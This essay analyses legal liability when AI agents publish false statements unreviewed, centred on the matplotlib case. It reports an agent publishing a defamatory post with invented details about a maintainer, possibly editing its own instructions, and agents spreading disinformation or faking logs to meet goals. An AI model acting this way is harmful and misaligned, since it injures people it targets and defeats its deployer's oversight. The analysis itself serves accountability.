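Someone who asks a chatbot a question can read the answer and decide not to repeat it. An AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as sending emails or publishing posts, without approval of each one, so it can make a false statement that nobody has reviewed. Its deployer, the person or organisation that put it to work, may first learn of the statement when somebody complains.

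### The matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part. In February 2026 he closed a proposed change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh, the post also "presented hallucinated details as truth". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to February 11 and notes that he disputed some of the claims. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online.

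The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh published their account. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog frequently about its work. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. When the agent told them about the negative feedback, they replied "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the post and did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes their apology, which was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

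This account is hard to check. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. In an earlier post, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that the software ran unattended, but the operator could still have sent one short message telling it to hit back. The operator even wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably left out a "not".

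Even proof that the operator had ordered the attack would not show that they had lied. They might have believed everything in the post.

The incident also led to a second falsehood involving AI, which was much easier to deal with because readers knew whom to blame. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Rathbun's operator, by contrast, never gave a name. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

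### Which tests fail

Courts can treat the breach as happening at signing because a signature ties a particular person to a particular document. That test is harder to apply to a blog post or sales email, which needs no signature, than to a court filing, which someone still has to sign. A company's name at the bottom of an email identifies the sender but doesn't show that anyone vouched for the contents. A lawyer who let an agent file motions under his login would be in much the same position as Mark McClinton in *Withers*, who had let a colleague add his electronic signature to papers he had not read.

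Tests of knowledge fail because a person cannot know that a statement is false without knowing that it exists. The agent may have opened a web page that contradicts its claim, in which case its records contain the truth, but no human has read that page.

Wilful blindness does not seem to apply either. Although "dont ask me" sounds like someone avoiding the truth, the operator appears to have been avoiding interruptions, and nothing in their account suggests that they expected the agent to publish something false.

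Negligence and recklessness depend on the risk of a false statement, not on whether someone foresaw the particular sentence, but that risk is harder to see with an agent. A lawyer who gets 30 citations from a chatbot knows where the errors could be. Someone who asks an agent to fix bugs should expect some bad code, but an attack on a reviewer's character is harder to foresee because it falls outside the task they set.

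### What the deployer still decides

Even if a deployer never sees the statement, their decisions before and after it appears can show what they knew or were willing to risk.

Deploying an agent includes choosing what it can do. Rathbun's operator gave the agent a public blog. If it had only been able to save drafts, it could have written the same post without harming anyone.

An agent's instructions can be evidence of what its deployer wanted. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions in a file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down" when it was right, but also told it not to be obnoxious. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was compared with the tricks people generally use to get past a model's safeguards. The file is weak evidence that the operator wanted a false attack, and slightly stronger evidence that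 they did not mind a quarrel.

OpenClaw also encourages agents to edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared in it. If the agent added that line, it shows only that the operator let the agent rewrite its own instructions, and is not evidence of what the operator wanted.

What a deployer knows about an agent's error rate helps show which risks they accepted. Suppose a company tests its agent on 300 sample emails and finds no false claims. The true rate could still be 1%, because about one in 20 such tests would come out clean at that rate. A campaign of 5,000 emails would then contain about 50 false claims. A clean test of 3,000 emails would rule out, with the same confidence, rates above about 0.1%, or about five false claims in the campaign. A manager who understands this arithmetic knows the risk she is taking, unlike one who honestly but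 mistakenly thinks a clean test means no errors.

A human may first consider the statement only when someone complains about it. As with chatbots, notice of a specific false output can turn a general awareness of errors into knowledge that the statement is false. But if the company also uses an agent to answer complaints, the warning may never reach a human. Rathbun did pass its bad reviews on to its operator, so the operator's reaction is at least available as evidence.

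### One false email, four deployers

Suppose a small firm sells payroll software and has an AI agent email 5,000 possible customers. Nobody reads the emails before they go out. Some claim that a rival is under investigation for losing customers' data. The agent made this up, and the rival loses sales. The table classifies the firm's conduct in four versions of the story.

| What the firm had done | Most likely finding | What could change it |
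| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested the agent and had no warning | No fault | If the test never covered claims about rivals, negligence |
| Not tested it | Negligence | If a manager knew it might invent such claims, recklessness |
| Ignored a complaint about the same claim | Recklessness | If a manager knew the complaint was right, deliberate falsehood; if nobody had read it, negligence |
| Told the agent to win at any cost | Recklessness | If the manager wanted lies, deliberate falsehood; if she never thought the agent might lie, negligence |

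The firm that tested its agent took reasonable care if the test resembled the real job. Checking 300 emails for prices and grammar would not show reasonable care if none of them required the agent to compare the firm with a rival. Even a firm that was not at fault would have to stop the emails and should correct them. In the United States, the FTC could also act against the claim as deceptive.

Failing to test the agent is probably negligent, since few firms would let a new salesman contact 5,000 customers without first hearing what he says. But the rival would also have to show that the failure caused its loss. If the agent makes such a claim in one email out of 1,000, a test of 300 emails would catch it only about a quarter of the time, but if it does so in one email out of 50, the same test would almost certainly catch it. Recklessness depends on what the firm's managers thought. They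 had probably heard that chatbots invent things, but might sincerely have believed that a sales agent would use only the firm's product sheets. An internal message in which a manager wrote "it makes things up, but we launch on Monday" would be much better evidence of recklessness than that general awareness.

In the third version, suppose the rival complains on Monday, quoting the claim and explaining how to check that there is no investigation. The agent repeats the claim on Thursday. The complaint cannot make the firm more culpable for emails sent before Monday. A manager who read the complaint and did nothing was reckless about Thursday's emails. If she checked, found the rival was right and still left the agent running, she knew it would probably repeat a false claim, and a court could fairly call that deliberate. If nobody opened the complaint, the firm was careless with its post, but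 nobody there knew of the problem. Having an agent handle complaints would not excuse the firm either, because it is unreasonable to arrange things so that no human can receive a warning.

The instruction "Win at any cost" is the hardest to classify, because sales managers often say this without meaning that people should lie. A human salesman generally understands the unspoken limits and may worry about being sacked, but a manager cannot safely assume that an agent will behave the same way. If she realised that it might take her literally and used it anyway, she was reckless. A court would probably find the falsehood deliberate only if her instruction was more specific, such as to say whatever would hurt the rival, true or not. She would then have intended to deceive customers, even though she did not know what the agent would write.

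By their own account, the matplotlib operator most resembles the firm that did not test its agent. Leaving the agent running after the angry reaction looks worse, but the instruction to "act more professional" suggests that the operator saw a problem with its manners and may not have realised that anything in the post was false.

### Whose knowledge counts

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program designed by its director, Mr Boonen. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the exchange's price data ran out. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine caused the data to run out, and B2C2's program sold ether to two other traders in 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 successfully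 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine had argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew this, which can make a contract void. But B2C2 did not learn of the trades until the next morning, so the majority of the judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known between writing the program and each trade. It would have been enough if he had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price and had meant to exploit this, even if he had not foreseen the exact mistake. Learning of the mistake later and leaving the program running to profit from it would also have counted. Boonen had done neither, and had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

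Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He found this easy to answer because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

If courts applied the majority's approach to false statements, it would work well for the ignored complaint, because knowledge that a deployer gains while the agent is running would count, even if the deployer did not know the exact sentence. But the test for knowledge in advance would be hard to meet, because a firm would have to know that its agent's claims about rivals would always be false, and hardly any firm will know that.

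Mance's approach would catch more deployers, but it suited *Quoine* because the price was obviously absurd, whereas a manager who read that a rival was under investigation might well have believed it. His test also treats people as having known something they did not. That may be acceptable for undoing a trade, but not for finding that someone lied.

Boonen's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected his choices. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and nobody chose each one. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own", and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses that problem.

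It is also less clear who counts as an agent's programmer. One company trains the model, someone else writes the agent software, and the deployer writes the instructions. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The Singapore judges referred to the programmer "or the person running the algorithm". That phrase fits a deployer quite well, since deployers now do part of the programming in plain English.

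A company has directors who can testify about what they knew, but with an AI agent, a court would have to look for the people behind it. Even so, SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes the UK Supreme Court as saying that judges can already identify a company's governing mind and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots".

### How much the user has to foresee

A negligence claim can succeed only if the harm was foreseeable. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an email. Krook thinks the user might be responsible if the email is defamatory, because the user can foresee that the agent will write some text and send it. However, the user could foresee this without foreseeing that the text would be false.

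Whether a deployer should have foreseen a falsehood depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Hardly anyone in early February 2026 would have predicted that a coding agent would publish an attack on a reviewer. It was much easier to predict that an agent blogging unsupervised about its dealings with people would eventually post something untrue about one of them. The broader description seems fairer, because people use agents so that they don't have to plan each action. But if the description is as broad as "something will go wrong", every deployer is negligent and the rule amounts to strict liability.

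Krook expects more harms to become foreseeable as the dangers become common knowledge. He also suggests a law modelled on England's Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers liable, even without fault, for animals they know are dangerous. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous would be responsible for what it did. In the case of the ignored complaint, the rival would only have to prove that the firm had received a warning, not what its managers thought of it. Krook acknowledges that the law would do little for the first victim of an agent that had seemed safe, so Rathbun's operator might have been liable for a second attack but not for the first.

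His paper is about crimes that agents might commit, and he finds that a party escapes liability in nine of 20 possible outcomes. That count exaggerates the gap in liability. The 20 outcomes come from five scenarios with four parties each, and one of the four is always the AI agent, which current law cannot hold liable, so five of the nine were certain.

Krook borrows an idea from Australian corporate law called "systems intentionality", under which a company's policies and practices can reveal its state of mind even if no individual intended the result. He applies it to AI developers, but it could also apply to deployers. If a firm sent every complaint to an inbox it knew nobody read, a court could find the firm reckless without identifying a reckless employee.

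### Evidence from the agent's design

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that an agent's independence will shield the people behind it from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was too general to make the user responsible, and nobody can sue the agents.

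One proposal is for the court to examine the agent itself, using its goals as a proxy for intent, its capacity for prediction as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The court then traces how these features and the actions of everyone involved led to the harm, to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

For the payroll firm, a court would ask whether the agent's only goal was sales, whether it could predict that an invented investigation would mislead customers, and whether anything prevented it from making unsupported claims about rivals. These features are good evidence of how much care the firm took if the firm chose them, but they may be better evidence of the vendor's care if the firm bought a finished product.

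The goals are less reliable as evidence of intent. A firm that wants honest sales may give its agent a sales target, and the agent may then find that lies sell better. Krook cites a similar example from IBM, in which a user asks an agent to boost a social media account and it posts disinformation because that gets views. The agent's behaviour might show that the user chose a bad target, but not that the user wanted to spread disinformation.

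Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want courts to weigh several factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and to treat it that way only for specific legal purposes. A court could then treat an agent's false claim as intentional to compensate the victim, without finding that the deployer had intended it. Like Mukherjee and Chang, Gervais and Nay would not make the AI system a legal person.

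### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose avoiding most questions about states of mind. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. This would apply even where a human acting directly would be liable only for recklessness or a deliberate act.

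Some argue that replacing a human with an AI agent should generally not lower a person's duty of care. If a human salesman invented an investigation while selling payroll software, his firm would normally have to answer for him, even if it had trained him well. Without this principle, the firm could reduce its liability by replacing him with an AI agent.

But Ayres and Balkin's two proposals may conflict when a firm has tested its agent properly. The firm took reasonable care, which suggests that it should not have to pay. Yet the law would presume that the agent intended to mislead customers, because that is a foreseeable consequence of sending them a false claim, and the firm is responsible for its agent. The principle about replacing humans also supports holding the firm liable. Ayres and Balkin call the two approaches mirror images, but a court would have to choose between them in this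 case.

Ayres and Balkin's argument also depends on why the law protects people who make honest mistakes. US defamation law makes public figures prove actual malice because people might otherwise be afraid to criticise them. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no political liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true of the program, but someone who deploys an agent to publish criticism of a politician may have as much to fear from a lawsuit as someone who writes the criticism personally.

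They keep the ordinary defamation rules, with some changes, for a person who prompts an AI model and then decides to publish the result. They would find actual malice if someone designed a prompt to produce damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it was true. That would cover a deployer who wanted lies. It is less clear which rule they would apply to a deployer who lets the agent decide what to publish.

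As with businesses' chatbots, objective standards are better suited to deciding compensation than to finding fraud or dishonesty. A deployer like Rathbun's operator might reasonably have to correct a false post and pay for the damage without being found to have lied.

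## Rules and records for agents that act with little review

When nobody reads an agent's messages, a court has to use whatever evidence survives to work out what the deployer knew. Lawmakers and courts can reduce the guesswork by deciding in advance who has to check the agent's work and what records they must keep. They can also decide who pays damages regardless of what anyone knew. The table compares the main options.

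| Design | Effect on the mental states | Who bears the cost | Easiest way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate that a person checked | Turns a skipped check into a lie about checking | The signer | Sign without checking |
| Compulsory records | Makes each state easier to prove | The deployer | Keep problems out of writing |
| Review of a sample | Turns general awareness of errors into knowledge of particular ones | The deployer | Review carelessly |
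| No "the AI did it" defence | None | A defendant who loses without it | Argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm |
| Developer liability for unintended actions | Makes them irrelevant to compensation | The developer, then its customers through prices | Blame the deployer's instructions |
| Truthfulness standard for the system | Replaces the person's state of mind with what AI could have recognised | The developer or deployer | Mislead people with true statements |

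### Certificates

The Fifth Circuit proposed, then abandoned, a rule requiring a certificate that a human had checked any AI output. Such a rule is attractive because people know whether they have checked something. A lawyer who files an agent's brief unread may be merely careless about its citations, but if he also certifies that a human checked them, knowing that nobody did, he has lied deliberately.

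According to Elrod, the proposal received thirteen comments, and the court replaced it with a reminder on its website. Her opinion also gives a reason to doubt that certificates change much. In June 2025 a judge in another case found that Heather Hersh had acted recklessly, and Hersh swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce its standards, including discussions about diligence and candour. A few months later she filed the brief with sixteen fabricated quotations.

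The Ninth Circuit relies on its ordinary signature requirement. Its advisory committee explained in a December 2025 note that the court's rules do not directly regulate how a filing is produced, but a signature attests that the signer has reviewed it. A lawyer may therefore let an agent write an entire brief. But if the agent also files the brief under the lawyer's login and the lawyer never reads it, the attestation is false even if every citation is correct.

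Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), a pair of orders issued in May, everyone who signs a court filing represents that they have read it and that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement about authorities took effect on June 15 and also covers people without lawyers. It goes further than Patricia Barksdale's similar wording for the federal Rule 11, which would be limited by the signer's knowledge and belief. In Florida, that kind of qualification applies only to a separate clause about having good grounds for the document. Read literally, the Florida requirement imposes strict liability, because a lawyer who checks carefully and still misses a fake case has made a false representation. Judges can soften this, because sanctions are optional and the signer must have a chance to respond first.

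The new clause covers only legal authorities, so it would not apply to witnesses like the police officers ChatGPT invented in Stephen Aarons's brief. A Florida court would have to deal with witnesses like these under the older clause about good grounds. It is also unclear whether "accurately cited" means only that the name and page are right or also that the case supports the point.

Florida's Supreme Court also barred lower courts from requiring people to disclose AI use, because local orders had become inconsistent. That is reasonable for briefs, since a person still has to read and sign them. Disclosure would be more useful for an agent's emails, because it could warn recipients that nobody may have read the message before it was sent. These emails also usually have no signature that a court could attach a duty to. A regulator could ask a manager to certify each month what testing and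 review the firm had done, which she could do honestly without having read every message.

### Records of what the deployer knew

When Hersh did not explain how she had verified the facts in her brief, Elrod concluded that she had not verified them at all. That was a fair inference, but Elrod would not have needed to make it if Hersh had kept a record of her checks.

A history of an agent's instructions should show who changed each line and when. Such a history would have shown whether the agent MJ Rathbun or its operator added "Don't stand down". Test results can show which risks the deployer knew about, but only if the record includes what the tests covered.

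Deployers need to record when each complaint arrived and when a person opened it. Much of Robby Starbuck's case against Google depends on who saw his letters and when. A record of corrections would show whether the deployer blocked the false claim or, like Rathbun's operator, only told the agent to be more professional.

Policies belong in the record too, because a deployer who wants credit for a policy should at least be able to produce it. The *LNU* lawyers relied on their firm's ban on AI, but the Ninth Circuit noted that they had not attached a written copy.

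Storing these records costs little. The larger drawback is that a deployer may have to hand them to a legal opponent, which gives managers a reason to discuss problems by phone rather than in writing. If an agent writes its own log, it can invent test results just as it can invent court cases, so the surrounding software should record events automatically.

Courts could discourage missing records by presuming that undocumented checks did not happen, much as Elrod did. The presumption should be rebuttable, because a small firm may have checked properly and kept poor notes.

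### Reviewing a sample

A deployer learns nothing from records that nobody reads, but reading all of them would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a month, 20 of which (0.2%) contain a falsehood, and an employee reviews a random 5%, or 500 messages. Each false message has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The employee therefore has about a 64% chance of catching at least one.

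The table assumes that each review takes two minutes and labour costs $30 an hour, so that reviewing a message costs $1.

| Share reviewed | Monthly cost | Chance of catching at least one falsehood | Falsehoods caught on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $100 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 5% | $500 | 64% | 1 |
| 10% | $1,000 | 88% | 2 |
| 20% | $2,000 | 99% | 4 |
| 100% | $10,000 | 100% | 20 |

These figures are also correct only if the reviewer recognises every falsehood she reads. If she recognises only half, a 5% review has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. Two minutes may be enough to check a price but not to find out whether a rival is under investigation.

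Reviewing 5% of messages is better for detecting that an agent sends false messages than for stopping them. On average, the review misses 19 of the 20 false messages, but over three months it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A manager who deploys an AI agent may know at first only that agents sometimes make mistakes, but once she catches a false claim, she knows that particular claim is false. If she could easily block it and instead lets the agent repeat it, a court could fairly call the repetition deliberate.

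She also has evidence about messages nobody has read. One falsehood in 500 suggests about 20 in the whole month, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 110. In *Flycatcher*, a lawyer's knowledge that his method would produce some faulty citations was enough for bad faith. A manager who learns that her agent is probably sending more falsehoods and does nothing is likewise at least reckless. If she corrects the message, searches the other 9,500 for the same claim and tightens the agent's instructions, she is not ignoring the risk, even if some errors remain.

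The 5% review would find nothing in about one month in three even if each month contained 20 falsehoods, so a clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. A clean sample still helps to show that the deployer took some care.

The deployer can catch more falsehoods by choosing which messages to read. If 400 of the messages mention another company and 15 of the 20 falsehoods are among them, a reviewer who reads those 400 could catch all 15 with less work than the random sample takes. But this works only for errors someone has expected. Hardly anyone reviewing a coding agent would have thought to search its blog for attacks on volunteers, so some of the review should stay random.

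### Thinning the review over time

A deployer can also start with complete review and reduce it as confidence grows. Suppose an AI prescribes acne medication from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Reviews in the first stage can prevent a bad prescription, but those in the second can only discover one after the patient may have started using it. If the AI chose wrongly for one patient in 100, the first 100 reviews would have about a 63% chance of including an error, and all 500 would have more than a 99% chance. If it chose wrongly for one patient in 500, all 500 reviews would have only a 63% chance. The schedule is good at finding common errors before most of the review stops, but it could easily miss rare ones. The short list of treatments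 limits the harm those rare errors can do.

The schedule also changes what the reviewing doctor can fairly be held responsible for. As long as she approves each prescription, her position is like that of a lawyer signing a brief. Once she checks only a sample, she cannot vouch for the prescriptions she has not seen, and whoever set the schedule is responsible for the decision to rely on the sample.

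A business could use the same approach by having a person approve an agent's first 100 emails and limiting the agent's claims about rivals to an approved list. It should return to full review after an error or a change of model, because 500 good results from the old model may be weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

### Who pays when the agent acted on its own

*California Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. The provision comes from the bill AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it narrow but targeted. False statements may not have been the main concern. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the announcement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy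 Krell, refers to AI that had coaxed children into self-harm.

In California, this law would rule out the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal in *Moffatt* understood Air Canada to be making. But the law doesn't create a new claim, so a rival suing the payroll firm whose agent invented an investigation would still have to prove whatever its claim required, such as negligence.

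The firm could still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. It could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that it had tested the agent carefully and could not have foreseen the claim. A jury might find the two arguments hard to tell apart. Defendants may also point to the fault of others, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The firm could therefore blame the company that sold it the agent, and that company could blame the firm's instructions. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, which would probably spare victims some of that dispute.

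Several proposals focus on developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. They call this an ambitious liability regime. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

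Such a rule would let victims recover money without proving what anyone knew. Judge Cason refused to impose a similar standard on OpenAI in *Walters*. For a false email, the result would depend largely on whether a statement about a rival counts as an action against that rival, and on whose intention matters. If the deployer told the agent to lie, the developer could argue that the lie was intended. Victims may also have trouble identifying the right developer. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so Scott Shambaugh would first have had to find out which model produced the attack.

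The SAFE AI Act would also produce records. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting and civil penalties among the act's measures. But these would apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, so a payroll firm's instructions and complaints would stay in its own files.

A developer could try to avoid paying damages by requiring each customer, by contract, to cover them. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would hold developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and would void such contracts. Small deployers would benefit most because they are least able to refuse a large vendor's terms.

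### A standard for the system itself

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging an AI system's statements without considering anyone's state of mind. It defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised that it was. An evaluator would consider what information the system had and how well contemporary AI understands the subject, but not why the system made the statement.

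Evans and colleagues considered requiring AI systems to be honest, meaning that they assert only what they believe, but saw two problems. Nobody can reliably tell what an arbitrary AI system believes, if it believes anything. A system that does better by making false statements might also come to believe them, either in training or because its developer arranged it, and so pass an honesty test. A test based on the statements themselves avoids both problems.

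In the payroll firm's case, an evaluator could give several current AI models the false email and the information the agent had, then ask whether that information supported the claim about an investigation. If nearly all of them flagged the claim as unsupported, it was negligent in this sense, regardless of what the firm's managers thought. This test is stricter than comparing a developer with its competitors, because it depends on what AI could have detected.

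The standard would rise as AI improved. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested reliably spotted nonexistent cases but missed nearly half of the wrong page references. An agent that cited an invented case would therefore clearly fail the standard today, while one that gave the wrong page might not. When the paper appeared in 2021, even an agent that cited an invented case might have met the standard.

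This kind of negligence is the system's, so someone still has to decide who is responsible for it. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if it built a system that did not aim robustly at truth, and whoever directed the system if their instructions caused the falsehood. If other sources misled the system, a penalty would probably not be appropriate. Courts already make similar distinctions, but these would apply only after the evaluator had identified the falsehood.

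The test deliberately excludes true statements that mislead, so an agent could truthfully write that it "cannot confirm" whether a rival is under investigation and leave customers worried. A body must also decide what is probably false, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. They therefore want the rules to target only egregious untruths, which are easier to identify when an agent invents a lawsuit than when it makes a disputed claim about politics.

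### Whether fault rules reward people who do not look

A firm that never tests its agent can say it did not know about the falsehoods, while a firm that reviews a sample of its agent's output creates evidence against itself. Outsiders may not notice whether a firm checks its agent.

Suppose each of the 20 false messages costs someone $1,000 and a court triples the damages for recklessness. A negligent firm that never checks its messages pays $20,000 a month. Another firm spends $500 reviewing a sample and $5,000 on improvements that halve the errors. If a court treats the remaining 10 falsehoods as reckless because the firm knew there would be some, the firm pays $30,000 in damages and $35,500 in all. If it owes only ordinary damages, it pays $15,500 in all.

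A review therefore hurts a firm only if courts punish it for finding a problem, and they should not. Recklessness requires a gross departure from law-abiding conduct, and a firm that finds a problem and halves it has probably not departed that far. Only a firm that intends to ignore the results should fear its own review.

A firm that never checks for falsehoods still escapes punishment for recklessness, which leaves it better off than it should be. Wilful blindness applies to few such firms, since it requires belief in a high probability that a fact exists. Liability without fault would help with compensation, because the firm would pay for its falsehoods whether or not it had checked. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability encourages companies to identify and test for risks before release. This argument is most convincing when a company's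 ignorance does not reduce the amount it owes.

Another approach rewards companies for checking what their agents say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to encourage openness by giving companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosures. But a rival that lost sales because of an agent's false claims would then bear the loss, and a company might buy a superficial audit to obtain the immunity. A better rule would protect companies from punitive damages if they check their agents' statements and act on what they find, but still make them compensate victims. For agents that contact large numbers of people, lawmakers could also require companies to check a minimum random sample of messages, so that a company could no longer gain by staying ignorant.

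### Whether a named reviewer becomes a scapegoat

Naming a person to review an agent's work shows whom to ask when something goes wrong. It also lets a company blame an employee who had no real chance of preventing the error. In *Ayinde*, for instance, a judge criticised a blameless paralegal because a misleading reply had gone out under her name.

An employee who reviewed all 10,000 messages over 20 working days would have to read 500 a day, which leaves less than a minute for each in an eight-hour day. She would approve most of them without checking, and every falsehood would then be on record as approved by a human. If she reviewed a 5% sample instead, she would have 25 messages a day and up to 19 minutes for each, which is often enough to open the sources and look for a supposed investigation.

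Besides time, a reviewer needs the authority to hold a message and pause the agent without asking the sales manager, whose target may depend on keeping it running. She should answer for carelessness in reviewing the messages she saw, but not for the 9,500 she never saw. Whoever set the sample size and the agent's powers should answer for those decisions. If the reviewer reports a false claim on Monday and her manager leaves the agent running until Friday, the record should show when he read the report and that he decided to keep the agent running.
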